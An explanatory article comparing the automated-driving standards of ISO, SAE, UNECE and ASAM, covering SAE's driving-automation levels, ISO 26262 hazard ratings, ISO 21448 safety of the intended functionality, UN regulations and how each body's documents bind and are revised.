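# ISO, SAE, UNECE and ASAM standards for automated driving compared: scope, overlap and omissions

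## Background: the four bodies, their documents and the shared vocabulary

In automated driving, hardware and software do all the driving of a road vehicle for a sustained period, with no human supervising. Together they are usually called an automated driving system (ADS). Lane centring and adaptive cruise control are not automated driving, because a person still has to watch the road and step in.

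Four international bodies write the main documents that companies and governments use to build, test and approve automated driving systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards institutes, and SAE International, a professional association of engineers, write voluntary standards. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum in which governments agree on vehicle regulations. ASAM, an industry association, defines the file formats that companies use to exchange road layouts, traffic situations and other test data. Most of the core documents appeared between 2016 and 2022. The bodies have revised several of them since, and the UN forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026.

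### Who writes the documents and who uses them

ISO has 167 national members, among them Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI, and its technical committees draft its standards. Connected Automated Driving's *Standardisation Bodies*, a directory on a European website for the field, describes the two committees most relevant here. TC 22 covers road vehicles over their whole life cycle and has eleven subcommittees. Subcommittee 32, for electrical and electronic components, produced the standards on functional safety and cybersecurity, while subcommittee 33 deals with vehicle dynamics and the testing of driving automation. TC 204 covers intelligent transport systems, including traffic management, public transport and vehicle control.

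The two committees' remits overlap. In 2017 TC 22 set up an ad hoc group to look for gaps and redundancies. A permanent coordination group with one co-chair from each committee has since replaced it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* (2025).

SAE has more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts, of whom over 9,000 volunteer on its standards. Its On-Road Automated Driving committee (ORAD) concentrates on systems that do the whole driving task and leaves emergency braking, short-range radio and similar subsystems to other committees. SAE's experts take part as individuals, not as delegates of their employers, whereas ISO's members are national bodies. In 2018 SAE and ISO formed a joint working group to revise J3016, SAE's best-known document, which defines the levels of driving automation. SAE says the group had representatives from nine countries.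 In 2021 SAE published the result as J3016 and ISO published it as PAS 22736. The texts differ only in number, name and small editorial points.

UNECE develops vehicle regulations through its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). The forum's working party on automated and connected vehicles, GRVA, has prepared the texts on automated driving since 2018. Only governments vote, with the European Union voting for its member states, but trade associations and standards bodies attend and submit drafts. GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE International* lists SAE's papers for the UN groups. In January 2024, for example, SAE joined the associations of carmakers (OICA) and suppliers (CLEPA) in a paper on updating the guidance to the UN regulation on software updates to reflect a new ISO standard on the same subject. That May, SAE briefed GRVA on the ORAD committee's work.

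ASAM's members are companies and institutes, including carmakers, suppliers, simulation software vendors and research organisations. They propose the projects and supply the people who carry them out.

The four bodies' documents also have different readers. Carmakers write ISO standards into supply contracts, so a maker of brakes or chips often first encounters them there. Government approval authorities, and the test houses they appoint, check vehicles against UN Regulations. Lawmakers and journalists use SAE's levels. ASAM's formats matter mostly to the engineers who run simulations.

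### How much each kind of document binds

ISO publishes different types of document depending on how settled the subject is. By ISO's definitions, an International Standard gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity. A Technical Specification covers work that is still in development or on which members cannot yet agree. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent market need through a quicker route to consensus. A Technical Report only provides information, such as survey data or a review of the state of the art. An International Standard needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against, while a PAS needs only a simple majority.

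None of these standards is law, but the word "voluntary" can mislead. A contract can make a standard binding between two firms, a court may take it as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done, and a regulator may refer to it, as in the software-update example above.

SAE International publishes several types of technical report, and *Preparation of SAE Technical Reports* (1992) gives SAE committees common guidelines for writing them. An SAE Standard records broadly accepted engineering practice. A Recommended Practice is a guide and may include material that is not yet broadly accepted. An Information Report collects reference data. J3016 is a Recommended Practice, and its use is, in SAE's words, "entirely voluntary".

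UN Regulations are made under a treaty, the 1958 Agreement. The parties to it in WP.29 adopt a regulation by a four-fifths majority of those present and voting. The regulation then takes effect for every party that does not object within six months, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It sets the conditions for type approval, a government authority's approval of a vehicle type before sale. Once one country has approved a type, the other countries that apply the regulation must accept the approval.

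The treaty therefore requires governments to recognize approvals, while domestic law determines whether every new car must comply. The European Union, for example, made the UN regulations on cybersecurity and software updates compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles two years later. The regulation on automated lane keeping applies only to manufacturers who choose to offer that feature.

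The United States never joined the 1958 Agreement, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no authority approves them in advance. It did join the 1998 Agreement, as did China, under which the parties adopt Global Technical Regulations by consensus. These contain technical requirements and tests but no mutual recognition, so they suit both self-certification and advance approval. A government that votes for one must put it through its own rule-making process, which can end without adoption. Requirements therefore vary between countries, and learned software adds to the differences. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reports that national rules on artificial intelligence differ enough to create extra hurdles for products meant for several markets.

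WP.29 also issues non-binding guidelines. ASAM's standards have no legal force either, but companies follow them for compatibility, since a test file in a private format is of little use to a partner with different software.

### Revision, reaffirmation and withdrawal

ISO reviews each International Standard at least every five years, and the responsible committee then confirms, revises or withdraws it. A PAS can last at most six years, after which ISO must convert or withdraw it. PAS 22736, which defines the levels of driving automation, came out in August 2021 and so reaches that limit in August 2027. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) already gives its status as "to be revised", and according to DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the German institute's project record, work on a successor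 began in August 2023. The successor is planned as a Technical Specification. If ISO keeps to that plan, the most widely used definitions in the field will still not be a full International Standard.

SAE (1998) made a similar commitment to review its documents at least every five years and then reaffirm, revise or cancel them. Since December 2010, SAE International has used the catalogue label "Revised" for an active document in an updated edition, not one that a newer text has replaced. "Reaffirmed" marks a document that a committee has reviewed and kept, and "Stabilized" marks one on a mature subject that SAE does not expect to change. J3016, which is labelled "Revised", was first issued in January 2014, with new editions in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021. Over those three later editions it grew from 30 pages to 41. On a five-year cycle, its next review fell due in April 2026.

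WP.29 amends its regulations by the same voting procedure it uses to adopt them. A supplement changes the text without affecting existing approvals, while a new "series of amendments" usually tightens the requirements and comes with transition dates. A country can stop applying a regulation on one year's notice. ASAM numbers its releases as software makers do, and a change in the first digit means that older files may no longer work.

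### The driving task and its limits

Most of the shared vocabulary comes from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines the dynamic driving task as everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The definition excludes choosing a destination or a departure time.

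The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers intend a feature to work. Each feature has a single ODD, which can combine road type, speed, weather, time of day, geography and traffic. In one of SAE's examples, a lorry collects parts at a fenced-off seaport and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daylight and on one prescribed route.

Fallback is the response when the system can no longer drive as intended, because something has failed or the vehicle is leaving its ODD. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. (The 2026 UN rules use "mitigated risk condition".) In one SAE example, a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene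 and asks the person in the driving seat to take over, and that person steers around the wreckage without needing to stop. In another, a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, pulls on to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who performs the fallback. At Level 3 a person performs it and may stop watching the road, but must remain ready to respond. After asking that person to take over, the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds. Some vehicles will stop in their path if nobody responds, though SAE classes that as a function of the vehicle and not of the ADS. At Level 4 the ADS performs the fallback, so nobody needs to respond, and a person in the driving seat is a passenger.

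| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | User who stands ready | Limited |
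| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

An ADS is a system at Level 3, 4 or 5. Levels apply to individual features, so one vehicle can have adaptive cruise control at Level 1 and a traffic-jam feature at Level 3. The vehicle's level at any moment depends on which feature is switched on. The manufacturer assigns each level according to the intended division of work between person and machine, so someone who ignores the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver.

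The level numbers also don't measure difficulty. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but SAE considers a Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather much harder to build. A feature's level therefore means little without its ODD. Criticisms of the levels are covered with SAE's own work.

### Verification and validation

SAE J3016 does not define verification or validation, but ISO's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, does. Verification is checking that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation is checking that the system, as specified, is safe enough in real use. For example, if a car is required to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres, tests that confirm detection at that distance verify the system. Checking whether 40 metres is enough on a wet road at night is part of validation. A system can pass every verification test and still be dangerous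 if its requirements are incomplete.

### The main documents of 2016–2022

The documents below are a small selection. Connected Automated Driving counted 341 published standards on connected and automated driving by March 2025, with another 48 in development. Its list includes standards from bodies other than these four, and its sixteen categories range from maps and connectivity to privacy and ethics.

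| Body | Document | Year | Legal force | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | ISO 26262, functional safety | 2018 (second edition) | Voluntary | Software requirements |
| ISO | ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | 2022 (PAS in 2019) | Voluntary | Validation |
| ISO and SAE | ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity engineering | 2021 | Voluntary | Software requirements |
| ISO | ISO/TR 4804, safety and cybersecurity of ADS | 2020 (ISO/TS 5083 replaced it in 2025) | Information only | General guidance |
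| ISO | ISO 22737, low-speed driving on predefined routes | 2021 | Voluntary | Testing |
| ISO | ISO 34501 and 34502, test scenarios | 2022 | Voluntary | Testing |
| SAE and ISO | J3016 / PAS 22736, levels and definitions | 2016, 2018, 2021 (PAS under revision) | Voluntary | General guidance |
| SAE | J3018, road tests of prototypes | 2019, 2020 | Voluntary | Testing |
| SAE | J3131, terms for system architecture | 2022 | Voluntary | General guidance |
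| UNECE | UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | In force 2021 | Binding on parties that apply it | Software requirements |
| UNECE | UN Regulation 156, software updates | In force 2021 | Binding on parties that apply it | Software requirements |
| UNECE | UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | In force 2021 (amended 2022) | Binding on parties that apply it | Testing and validation |
| UNECE | Guidelines for validating ADS | 2022 | Guidance only | Validation |
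| ASAM | OpenDRIVE, road networks | 2020 (1.6), 2021 (1.7) | Voluntary | Testing |
| ASAM | OpenSCENARIO, traffic situations | 2020 (1.0), 2022 (2.0) | Voluntary | Testing |

"Testing" covers several activities. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2019), the earlier of the two J3018 editions in the table, covers running prototypes safely on public roads with a test driver on board. It does not cover how well a finished product performs. ISO 34502 deals with choosing which traffic situations to test, and ASAM's formats are used to describe those situations.

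Several gaps in the list have since narrowed. In 2023 ISO published ISO 24089, on software updates, and ISO 34503, on describing operational design domains. ISO (2023) attributes ISO 34503 to the same TC 22 subcommittee that handles the testing of driving automation. ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, followed in 2024.

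## ISO: arguing safety through the engineering process

ISO's work on automated driving mostly concerns how engineers develop a vehicle, rather than how the finished vehicle must perform. ISO 26262, on functional safety, and ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), contain no test course or required braking distance. A manufacturer applies them by searching for hazards, reducing the risk from each, checking the result and keeping records to support an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

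One argument for basing safety on the engineering process is that tests cannot cover everything that happens in open traffic. Nobody can list every combination of roads, weather, animals, broken equipment and human behaviour. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, warns that the number of requirements for an automated vehicle explodes and may even become infinite. A car that passed a thousand regulatory tests would still meet situations outside them. Proving safety statistically through test driving is also impractical. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a paper by eleven car, software and component companies, puts the average distance between two fatal crashes at 228 million km in the United States and 661 million km on German motorways. A test fleet would have to cover such distances many times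 over to show that it was safer than human drivers, and strictly speaking, nobody could change the system during that time.

Software strengthens the case for arguing safety through the engineering process. Hardware fails at random, so a second copy of a part protects against failure of the first. Software errors come from mistaken requirements or coding mistakes, and every copy contains them. Even separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same errors. According to Schildbach, specialists widely agree that software quality depends above all on how people develop it, and that testing afterwards cannot make up for a poor process. ISO's standards still call for extensive testing, but hazard analysis determines what engineers test and why.

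### Rating a failure under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. The first edition, in 2011, covered passenger cars, and the second, in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) describes the first steps, in which engineers define the function, work out how dangerous its failures would be and set safety goals.

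The first step is the item definition. An item is a vehicle function, such as steering, together with the system that carries it out, from sensor to controller to actuator. Engineers describe what the function does, its limits and what it interacts with, and choose the hardware and software later.

Companies normally keep the resulting analyses secret. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is a rare published example, for a driverless truck that follows German road crews along the motorway hard shoulder. The first item definition let the truck use the right-hand lane to get round obstacles, but the team dropped this as too difficult for the project's resources. They limited the truck to the hard shoulder and the lanes where traffic joins and leaves, at about 10 km/h.

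The hazard analysis and risk assessment comes next. Engineers ask how each function could go wrong. For an automated vehicle depot, *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) follows the truck team's procedure and applies four guide words to every function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. This identified eight hazards. The depot's engineers then paired the hazards with situations that combined a speed range, either below 10 mph or between 10 and 25 mph, with pedestrians either kept out or free to walk about. A hazard in a particular situation is a hazardous event, which receives three ratings.

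| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | No injuries | Light to moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | |
| Exposure (E): how often the situation arises | Almost never | Very low probability | Low probability | Medium probability | High probability |
| Controllability (C): whether people can avoid the harm | Controllable in general | Simply controllable | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control | |

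The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ISO provides a lookup table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A total of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, means "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary good engineering is enough.

A fault in a lane-keeping function could make a car drift towards oncoming traffic on a country road. Severity is S3 because a head-on collision can kill, and exposure is E4 because people often drive on such roads. If most drivers would feel the pull and steer back, controllability is C2. The ratings add up to 9, so the event gets ASIL C. In a car with no driver, nobody can steer back, so controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10 and the event gets ASIL D.

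For every hazardous event with an ASIL, engineers write at least one safety goal, such as "prevent unintended steering", and assign it that ASIL. They then derive requirements from the goal, such as a monitor that detects the fault, a warning, a second steering motor, or a way to bring the car to a safe state. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them. Engineers can lower the ASIL of individual parts by splitting a requirement between redundant parts, if those parts are sufficiently independent.

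An ASIL therefore sets how much care a function needs. It doesn't measure how safe the product is, although people in the industry often talk as if it did. The British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA complains in its slides on the standard's history, *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), that people use the term too readily and without context. Higher grades bring stricter methods, more independent review and tighter limits on random hardware faults. For ASIL D, the 2011 edition's target was ten dangerous faults in a billion hours of operation.

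### Ratings for a vehicle with no driver

The controllability scale works well for a car with an attentive driver, who is also the last defence against failures that the engineers did not foresee. Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis written with the truck maker Scania, argues that automated vehicles must be designed more rigorously because they lose that defence. Schildbach expects controllability to rise generally to C3 from Level 3 upwards, which gives most safety goals a high grade. Engineers then have to apply the most demanding methods to much of the vehicle, and the grades are less useful for deciding where to concentrate.

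The hard-shoulder truck shows that the outcome is not automatic. Nobody was on board who could be hurt or intervene, so Stolte and colleagues considered what surrounding drivers could do. If the truck moved sideways into the right-hand lane at 0.4 metres per second, a car driver would easily see it and brake or swerve. They rated the event S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B.

The team also used the method to change the design. They first rated crossing the hard-shoulder marking as an ASIL D hazard, and that rating applied to the sensors, control logic and actuators. They then added a separate safety goal, rated ASIL D, that limited the steering angle. With this limit, the truck could only drift across the line slowly, which gave other drivers time to react, so the original goal dropped to ASIL B.

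Detecting people and vehicles in the truck's path received only QM, even though the truck could severely injure someone standing in front of a broken-down car if it failed to stop. The grade was this low because the team judged that a person could easily step aside. That judgement depends entirely on the truck's low speed and would not hold for a robotaxi at 50 km/h, so a grade can't be interpreted without the item definition behind it.

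For faster vehicles, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding two measures to controllability. Transferability is the system's ability to hand the driving to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition in time, and predictability is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do. The paper grades transferability from T0, a seamless transfer, to T3, no achievable fallback, and compares the grade claimed for the design with the grade that tests support in a given place. A truck might be graded T1 by design because it can pull onto the shoulder, but only T2 on a stretch where the shoulder is blocked. The maker would then have to qualify the claim, test further or remove that stretch from the operational design domain.

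Comparing promise with evidence is useful whether or not the ASIL scale changes, but counting fallback in the rating is harder to accept. ISO 26262 has engineers rate a hazard as if the planned safety mechanisms did not exist, because the rating determines how good those mechanisms must be. If having a fallback lowered the rating, the requirements on that fallback would be weaker, even though the vehicle depends on it.

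Many car functions respond to a fault by switching off and leaving the driver to carry on. An automated driving system with no driver to take over has to keep driving at least until the vehicle has stopped somewhere acceptable. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added guidance on fault tolerance, which helps with this problem, but the standard was not written for driverless cars.

### Good driving lies outside ISO 26262

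ISO 26262 covers physical harm to people but not damage to property. It excludes electric shock, fire, smoke and similar hazards unless a malfunction of the electronics directly causes them. It refers to cybersecurity but leaves cybersecurity engineering to ISO/SAE 21434. Its largest exclusion is that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems (ISO, 2018).

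ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. This matters little for brakes, since engineers have known for a century what brakes should do. For an automated driving system, it leaves out most of the difficulty. A car that mistakes a cyclist for a road sign may have flawless hardware and code that matches its specification. ISO explains in the introduction to *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality to be safe and deals with departures from it.

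### ISO 21448: when the system works as built

ISO 21448 addresses that assumption. It began in January 2019 as a 54-page Publicly Available Specification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) defined SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings of the intended function or from reasonably foreseeable misuse by people. Wood and colleagues read the 2019 text as covering only Levels 1 and 2 and had to extrapolate it to Levels 3 and 4. The full standard, published in June 2022, covers every level of driving automation, runs to 181 pages and adds a clause on the period after customers start to use the function.

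Its central term is functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means engineers specified the wrong behaviour or left out a case. A performance insufficiency means the technology is not capable enough, for example because a sensor's range is too short. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in a scenario, sets off hazardous behaviour.

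Misuse can be such a condition. ISO's examples are a driver who stops paying attention while using a Level 2 system and a driver who believes that a function is on when it is off. Manufacturers must plan for such behaviour because it is foreseeable. The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". It covers remote assistance when this can lead to a hazard, which matters for driverless fleets.

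The standard sorts all the scenarios that a vehicle might meet into four areas.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: the system copes and the developers know it | Area 4: the system would cope, but nobody has looked |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: the developers know that the system fails here | Area 3: the system would fail, and nobody knows |

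Engineers work to shrink Area 2 by changing the system and Area 3 by finding the scenarios in it, which then become known problems to solve.

A car that uses a camera to detect stationary vehicles in its lane is driving on a motorway, with the sun low and almost straight ahead. Glare washes out the image, and the car doesn't brake for a broken-down lorry. The camera is working properly and meets its specification. The performance insufficiency is the limited range of brightness that the camera can handle, and the triggering condition is the sun's position in its field of view. There may also be an insufficiency of specification if nobody specified how the camera should perform when facing the sun. ISO notes that the optical properties of the windscreen can matter for a camera, so a scratched windscreen that scatters the glare belongs in the same analysis. If the sun's heat had destroyed part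 of the sensor, ISO 26262 would apply instead.

The low-sun scenario stays in Area 3 until an engineer proposes it or a test car encounters it. It then moves to Area 2, and the team can act. ISO 21448 describes several remedies. The team can improve the system, perhaps by adding a radar, which glare doesn't affect. It can restrict the function by lowering the speed or by ruling out low sun altogether, in which case the car must be able to recognise low sun and respond safely. It can also have the system hand control to a person who is ready to take it. Tests with the sun at measured angles then show whether the scenario has reached Area 1.

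Some scenarios always remain in area 3. The same team may not have thought of a wet road that reflects the sun into the camera from below. Engineers look for such cases with long test drives, simulation and systematic variation of scenarios (the subject of the ISO 34500 series), then estimate the remaining risk. They compare that estimate with the acceptance criterion they set when evaluating the hazards, and can recommend release if the evidence meets it. Under the clause added in 2022, the manufacturer watches for SOTIF problems in the field after release and resolves them.

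A weakness of this scheme is that even a diligent team can only infer how many hazardous scenarios it missed. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that ISO 21448 presumes developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment, even though the standard acknowledges that gaps may exist. This presumption is easy to accept for a car-park shuttle, but the safety argument for a robotaxi in a large city depends mostly on it.

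Several standards can apply to one crash. ISO divides the causes roughly as follows.

| Cause of the hazard | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of artificial intelligence | ISO 21448 |
| Displays and controls that confuse or overload the user | ISO 21448; European principles on human-machine interfaces |
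| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attacks on security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| The sensor technology itself, such as a lidar beam that harms eyes | Specialised standards, such as IEC 60825 on lasers |

ISO/PAS 8800 has since added detail on artificial intelligence.

### One guide for the whole system: ISO/TR 4804 and ISO/TS 5083

Because the work was divided in this way, a company building a Level 4 car still needed guidance that covered the whole vehicle. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, published in 2019 by eleven companies including BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Baidu and Intel, was an attempt to provide this. It starts from twelve principles, drawn mostly from publications by public authorities and consumer associations. One principle requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition if its operator ignores a request to take over. Another calls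 for behaviour that other road users can understand and predict.

Wood and colleagues then worked out which capabilities a vehicle needs to satisfy the principles, which components can provide them, and how to test the result. They used four imaginary products as examples throughout: a Level 4 car-park function limited to 10 km/h, a Level 3 traffic-jam function limited to 60 km/h, a Level 3 motorway function that reaches 130 km/h, and a Level 4 city vehicle limited to 70 km/h that needs a safety driver except in a very small area.

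ISO adopted much of this in December 2020 as the Technical Report ISO/TR 4804. The contents page of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020) follows the industry paper almost chapter by chapter, down to the annex on deep neural networks. One addition concerns the aim. The companies had put a "positive risk balance" at the top, meaning fewer or milder crashes than with average human drivers. The ISO report sets the avoidance of unreasonable risk beside it. It also names five challenges for testing at Levels 3 and 4:

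- showing statistically that the system is safe enough with no driver to help;
- the moments when a driver takes over;
- scenarios that nobody knows about yet;
- the many versions and configurations of one system;
- components that rely on machine learning.

ISO withdrew the report in spring 2025 and replaced it with a Technical Specification, ISO/TS 5083:2025. According to BSI, the specification gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of an automated driving system in a road vehicle, from design through verification and validation to the period after deployment.

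The specification covers Levels 3 and 4 and includes trucks and buses. It excludes motorcycles, mopeds and safety during development work such as road trials. It also excludes Level 5, which makes sense because its method relies on stating where the vehicle will operate. The exemption for systems already in operation or under development when ISO published the document has more practical effect, because robotaxi services that were running before 2025 can ignore the specification without contradicting it.

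### Where ISO does set performance tests

ISO also publishes performance tests. ISO 22737:2021, from the committee on intelligent transport systems, covers low-speed automated driving on predefined routes, typically by shuttles on a campus, in a business park or between a station and a car park. The vehicles operate at Level 4 and at no more than 32 km/h. The standard sets requirements for the operational design domain and minimum performance, and gives procedures for testing them, including how the vehicle responds to pedestrians and cyclists. A shuttle fails if it does not stop for a dummy pedestrian under the stated conditions. The standard does not specify which sensors to use.

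A committee can write such a test because the function is narrow. The route is fixed, the low speed keeps stopping distances short, and most of the important encounters are easy to name. The same reasoning applies to components. A recent standard covers steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the road wheels. According to iTeh Standards' *May 2026* (2026), a retailer's summary of new publications, the standard lists five critical safety goals with their ASIL grades, so the committee has already done part of the hazard analysis for its users. It also prescribes manoeuvres for testing whether a driver can control the car after a fault.

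Nobody has written tests like those in ISO 22737 for a car that drives at ordinary speeds through a whole city. The standard therefore supports the process approach more than it undermines it, because its tests depend on restrictions that most automated driving products are meant to operate without. A shuttle could also stop for every test dummy and still have faults the tests don't cover, such as a badly designed power supply, so its maker needs ISO 26262 as well.

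### Who judges the remaining risk

One complaint about process standards is that manufacturers assess their own work. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", and in practice a company's engineers decide what those concepts allow. For the hard-shoulder truck, experts on the project judged every severity and controllability rating. A review by Van Eikema Hommes, quoted in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), also found that ISO 26262 gives too little guidance on identifying hazards. The 2019 industry paper reserves each company's right to choose the standards and processes that suit it best.

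Koopman and Widen add that companies commonly assess hazards one at a time and treat the vehicle as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risk of the whole vehicle, so dozens of small risks could each pass and together make the car dangerous. Some harms are also hard to capture in a list of hazards. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its operations. Many of the robotaxis had stopped because stopping seemed safe, and nobody could definitely show that an injury followed, but blocking a fire engine still puts people in danger.

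Defenders of the standards can point to several checks. ISO 26262 requires confirmation measures, which are reviews, audits and assessments of the safety work. At ASIL D the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over the release. Courts provide an outside check. As Schildbach explains, manufacturers in the European Union are liable for damage from defective products even without fault. Some countries, including Germany, excuse a manufacturer who could not have recognised the defect given the state of technology, and lawyers largely look to ISO 26262 to establish the state of technology in functional safety. A company that skipped steps would have trouble using this defence. In countries that apply UN Regulations, an approval authority may also examine the file before sale.

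Fixed tests involve judgement too. The committee that chose 32 km/h and a particular pedestrian dummy also decided how much risk was acceptable, once for everybody and in a published document.

The defence answers the charge of carelessness well. An independent assessor can spot a missing hazard or an implausible C1 rating, and a written acceptance criterion is harder to relax after disappointing results. The defence is weaker on whether the criterion is strict enough to begin with. The assessor may work for the same company, a court usually acts after someone has been hurt, and neither standard gives an overall figure for tolerable deaths or injuries. Process standards don't have to treat hazards one by one. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, also relies on the manufacturer's argument, but it highly recommends summing risk across the whole vehicle. ISO could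 ask for the same without prescribing driving tests.

Some of the trouble lies in how companies use the documents. HORIBA MIRA still sees "tick box" mentalities in the industry, although ISO 26262 is a process framework that specifies what companies need to do but not necessarily how. A manufacturer that fills in every form without looking hard for hazards follows the letter of the standard but not its purpose.

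### The next editions

ISO is revising both standards, and ISO 26262 is much further along. National standards bodies have been voting on its draft third edition since 14 October 2026, in a twelve-week ballot that closes in early January 2027. The project pages for Part 8 (supporting processes) and Part 10 (general guidelines) both list the October date. HORIBA MIRA expected publication in the last quarter of 2027 but warned that the date could change.

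The revisers have to deal with the meaning of "item", a concept from a time when braking and steering were separate systems with their own electronics. In newer cars a few central computers run many functions, so the boundaries between items are no longer obvious. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project record at the German standards institute, changes the working title of Part 3 from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The boundary with ISO 21448 seems likely to stay. The draft scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* still excludes nominal performance, so a third edition based on it will again have no requirements for how well a fault-free car drives.

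Work on the second edition of ISO 21448 started a year later, on 14 October 2025, according to DIN. In 2026 it was still an approved project with no draft out for a vote. ISO's French-language project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists the same scope as the 2022 edition, including Levels 1 to 5 and remote users.

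## SAE: common definitions and voluntary guidance

ISO 21448 covers Levels 1 to 5 of driving automation, as defined in SAE J3016. J3016 contains no tests or safety requirements. SAE's other documents on automated driving mostly add definitions or voluntary advice on matters such as road trials.

The argument for stopping there is that the technology is still changing. A limit on speed, stopping distance or crash rate has to assume a particular kind of vehicle, and when SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014, nobody knew which kinds would reach customers. A committee writing limits then would probably have assumed a private car with a person in the driving seat. Those limits would have suited today's robotaxis badly, which have no one in the driving seat and get help from operations centre staff when they are stuck.

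Limits also depend on definitions. If a parliament requires a data recorder in every "automated vehicle", carmakers and courts have to know whether the term covers a car with lane centring. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, makes this point in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). She concedes that J3016 is a convention that could have been different, but says its critics "couldn't even be having these arguments without this framework". *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the document's tenth anniversary, describes how the vocabulary began with technical terms and later added human roles.

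The argument is weaker for products that have settled down, such as the low-speed shuttles that ISO's performance tests cover.

### Four revisions of J3016

The original J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), was an Information Report. It listed every level from no automation to full automation but defined only the top three in detail.

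J3016 became a Recommended Practice with its September 2016 edition, which defined all six levels and kept their names and numbers. The edition also replaced most uses of "driving mode" with "operational design domain". A driving mode was a type of traffic situation, such as merging onto a motorway or crawling through a jam, and didn't cover conditions like weather and daylight. Also in September 2016, the US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking credits that policy with making J3016 the de facto global standard.

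In June 2018 SAE added terms for vehicles that travel with no driver. "Driverless operation" means that nobody on board is a driver or has to be ready to take over. A "dual-mode vehicle" can make whole trips either that way or with a person driving. The committee avoided "driverless vehicle" because people applied it to almost any car with some automation. It also introduced "driver support feature" for Levels 1 and 2, to separate them from automated driving. According to SAE International, the committee left open "after considerable debate" whether a vehicle built to run without a driver could be Level 3 if the person ready to take over sat somewhere else. SAE left that question to the next revision, which it planned to write with ISO.

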